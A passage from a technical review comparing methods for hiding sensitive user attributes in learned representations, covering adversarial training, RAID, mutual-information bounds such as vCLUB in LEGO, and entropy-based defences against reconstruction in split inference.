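The fairest comparison in the paper is between methods adjusted to give similar levels of protection. It covers one recommender (NCF), one attribute (gender) and a smaller set of film ratings. RAID had an NDCG of 0.085 and adversarial training 0.074. An older method that also pulls users' representations together, but without RAID's common centre, scored 0.0835 when used during training. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from dropping the attacker, and little from RAID's way of matching.

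The paper's appendix plots running times and describes RAID as significantly more efficient than adversarial training at the same learning rate. Training stopped when the sum of the two losses settled. This rule favours RAID because adversarial training that cycles might take very long to settle, even if it produced a usable encoder much earlier. It would be better to compare the methods after giving each a fixed amount of computing time, including tuning.

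Recommender researchers often call this task *attribute unlearning*. *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024) points out that retraining from scratch can't remove the attribute, because it was never in the training data. There is also no ideal retrained model to compare a defence with, so even a defence trained without an attacker can only be tested by attacking it.

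### Bounding the information

The remaining methods minimise an estimate of the mutual information between the representation and the attribute. If the estimate never falls below the true value, a small estimate protects against every attacker. Whether training becomes adversarial again depends on how the estimate changes when the network that computes it is badly trained.

Moyer and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, found a bound that fails safely. The encoder computes $Z$ from the input $X$ alone, so

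$$I(S;Z) = I(X;Z) - H(X|S) + H(X|Z,S).$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the input that remains when someone knows both the representation and the attribute. A decoder that reconstructs the input from both has a loss at least that large. Replacing the term with the decoder's loss therefore gives an upper bound on the leakage.

Suppose the input $X$ is two independent coin flips, one for gender $S$ and one for taste, so $H(X|S)$ is 1 bit. If the representation $Z$ is the taste flip, $I(X;Z)$ is 1 bit. A perfect decoder has no loss because it receives gender separately, so the bound is $1-1+0=0$. If $Z$ is the gender flip, $I(X;Z)$ is still 1 bit, but the decoder loses 1 bit because it has no information about taste, so the bound is $1-1+1=1$.

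A badly trained decoder makes the leakage look larger than it is. The encoder is also trained to help the decoder succeed, so training doesn't cycle. The weakness is that nobody knows $H(X|S)$ for real data such as photographs. This term stays constant during training, so the developer can lower the bound without knowing $H(X|S)$, but can't say how many bits still leak. The method also penalises $I(X;Z)$, all the information the representation holds about the input, so it may discard useful information.

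*LEGO* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different estimate, called vCLUB, to hide several attributes of recommender users at once. A network $q$ predicts the attribute from the representation. The estimate is the average log-probability that $q$ gives to users' true attributes, minus the average it gives to attributes drawn at random from other users. In each round, the developer trains $q$ to predict the attribute better, then changes the representation to lower the estimate.

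Training $q$ this way is exactly how a training attacker learns. In the toy game, with $q$ in the attacker's place, the estimate works out to

$$\tfrac12\,vw,$$

which is the linear payoff that makes the players circle. Nor is it a reliable upper bound. At $w=1$ the true leakage is 0.69 in natural-log units, but the estimate is 0.5 at $v=1$, zero at $v=0$ and negative when $v$ is negative. vCLUB is an upper bound only if $q$ is accurate enough, so the game has returned under another name. LEGO also limits how far each representation can move from its original, which may keep the circling small.

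LEGO's main advantage is that it makes new attributes easier to add. It makes a copy of the representations for each attribute, hides that attribute in the copy, and adds the copies together with learned weights. If users later ask to hide their location as well as gender and age, the developer prepares one new copy and relearns three weights. Adversarial training with one attacker per attribute would have to start again. Yu and colleagues report better protection and efficiency than existing methods on three datasets.

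Adding the copies can also undo some of the protection. The copy that hides age may still contain gender, and vice versa, so their sum can contain weaker traces of both. Yu and colleagues give a theoretical guarantee for the combination, based on the mutual information and the limit on movement. But their argument also depends on estimates from $q$, so new attackers should test the combined representation as well as the separate copies.

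*Inf2Guard* (Noorbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses information bounds to defend against membership, dataset-property and reconstruction attacks. Its bounds also rely on networks that train alongside the encoder, so the developer again has to keep an estimator up to date.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) avoid this for reconstruction attacks on split inference, where a phone runs the first layers of a model and a server runs the rest. They maximise the uncertainty about the input that remains once someone has seen the representation. Among all errors of a given average size, Gaussian ones have the highest entropy, so for an input of $d$ numbers

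$$\text{mean squared error per number} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2\pi e}\,e^{2h(X|Z)/d}.$$

The bound holds for every reconstruction attack. Xia and colleagues estimate the entropy by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the representations, so training needs no attacker network. The bound covers only squared error, however, and a blurred face can have a large squared error and still reveal the person's gender.

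### When the game is still worth playing

A learned attacker can find leaks that the developer didn't anticipate. In the LEACE example, a network with one hidden layer could learn from the data that the size of the second number reveals gender. A kernel or a distance can detect this too, but only if the developer chose one that responds at the right scale. With hundreds of dimensions and leaks at several scales, a suitable kernel or distance is hard to choose in advance.

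Adversarial training has an even greater advantage when the attribute has many values. For an attribute with k values, LEACE removes up to k − 1 directions. CelebA has 10,177 identities, and the face representations used by He et al. have 768 dimensions, so removing identity could erase the whole representation. Distribution matching would have to estimate a separate distribution for each person from about 20 photographs. RAID was tested on attributes with at most seven values. An attacker network can apply what it learns from some identities to others, which helps to explain how Klein and Nabi could use one to hide about 10,000 identities.

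Neither advantage makes the result safer by itself, because the encoder can still learn to evade a flexible attacker. An exact method at least makes clear which attackers it covers.

Comparisons under equal tuning would help settle the matter, but there is little evidence from them so far. RAID's matched test covers one case. Eid's team also compared adversarial defences with their own erasure-based one under matched conditions, but couldn't rank most of the methods.

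For an attribute with two or three values, it is sensible to start with the methods that need less computation. LEACE takes one pass over stored representations, and training a nonlinear attacker on the output is a quick way to check whether that was enough. If it wasn't, distribution matching is the next thing to try. Adversarial training is worth the extra computation when the attribute has too many values to match, or when the thing to hide is a whole photograph or sentence and a reconstruction's likeness to the original matters more than its squared error.
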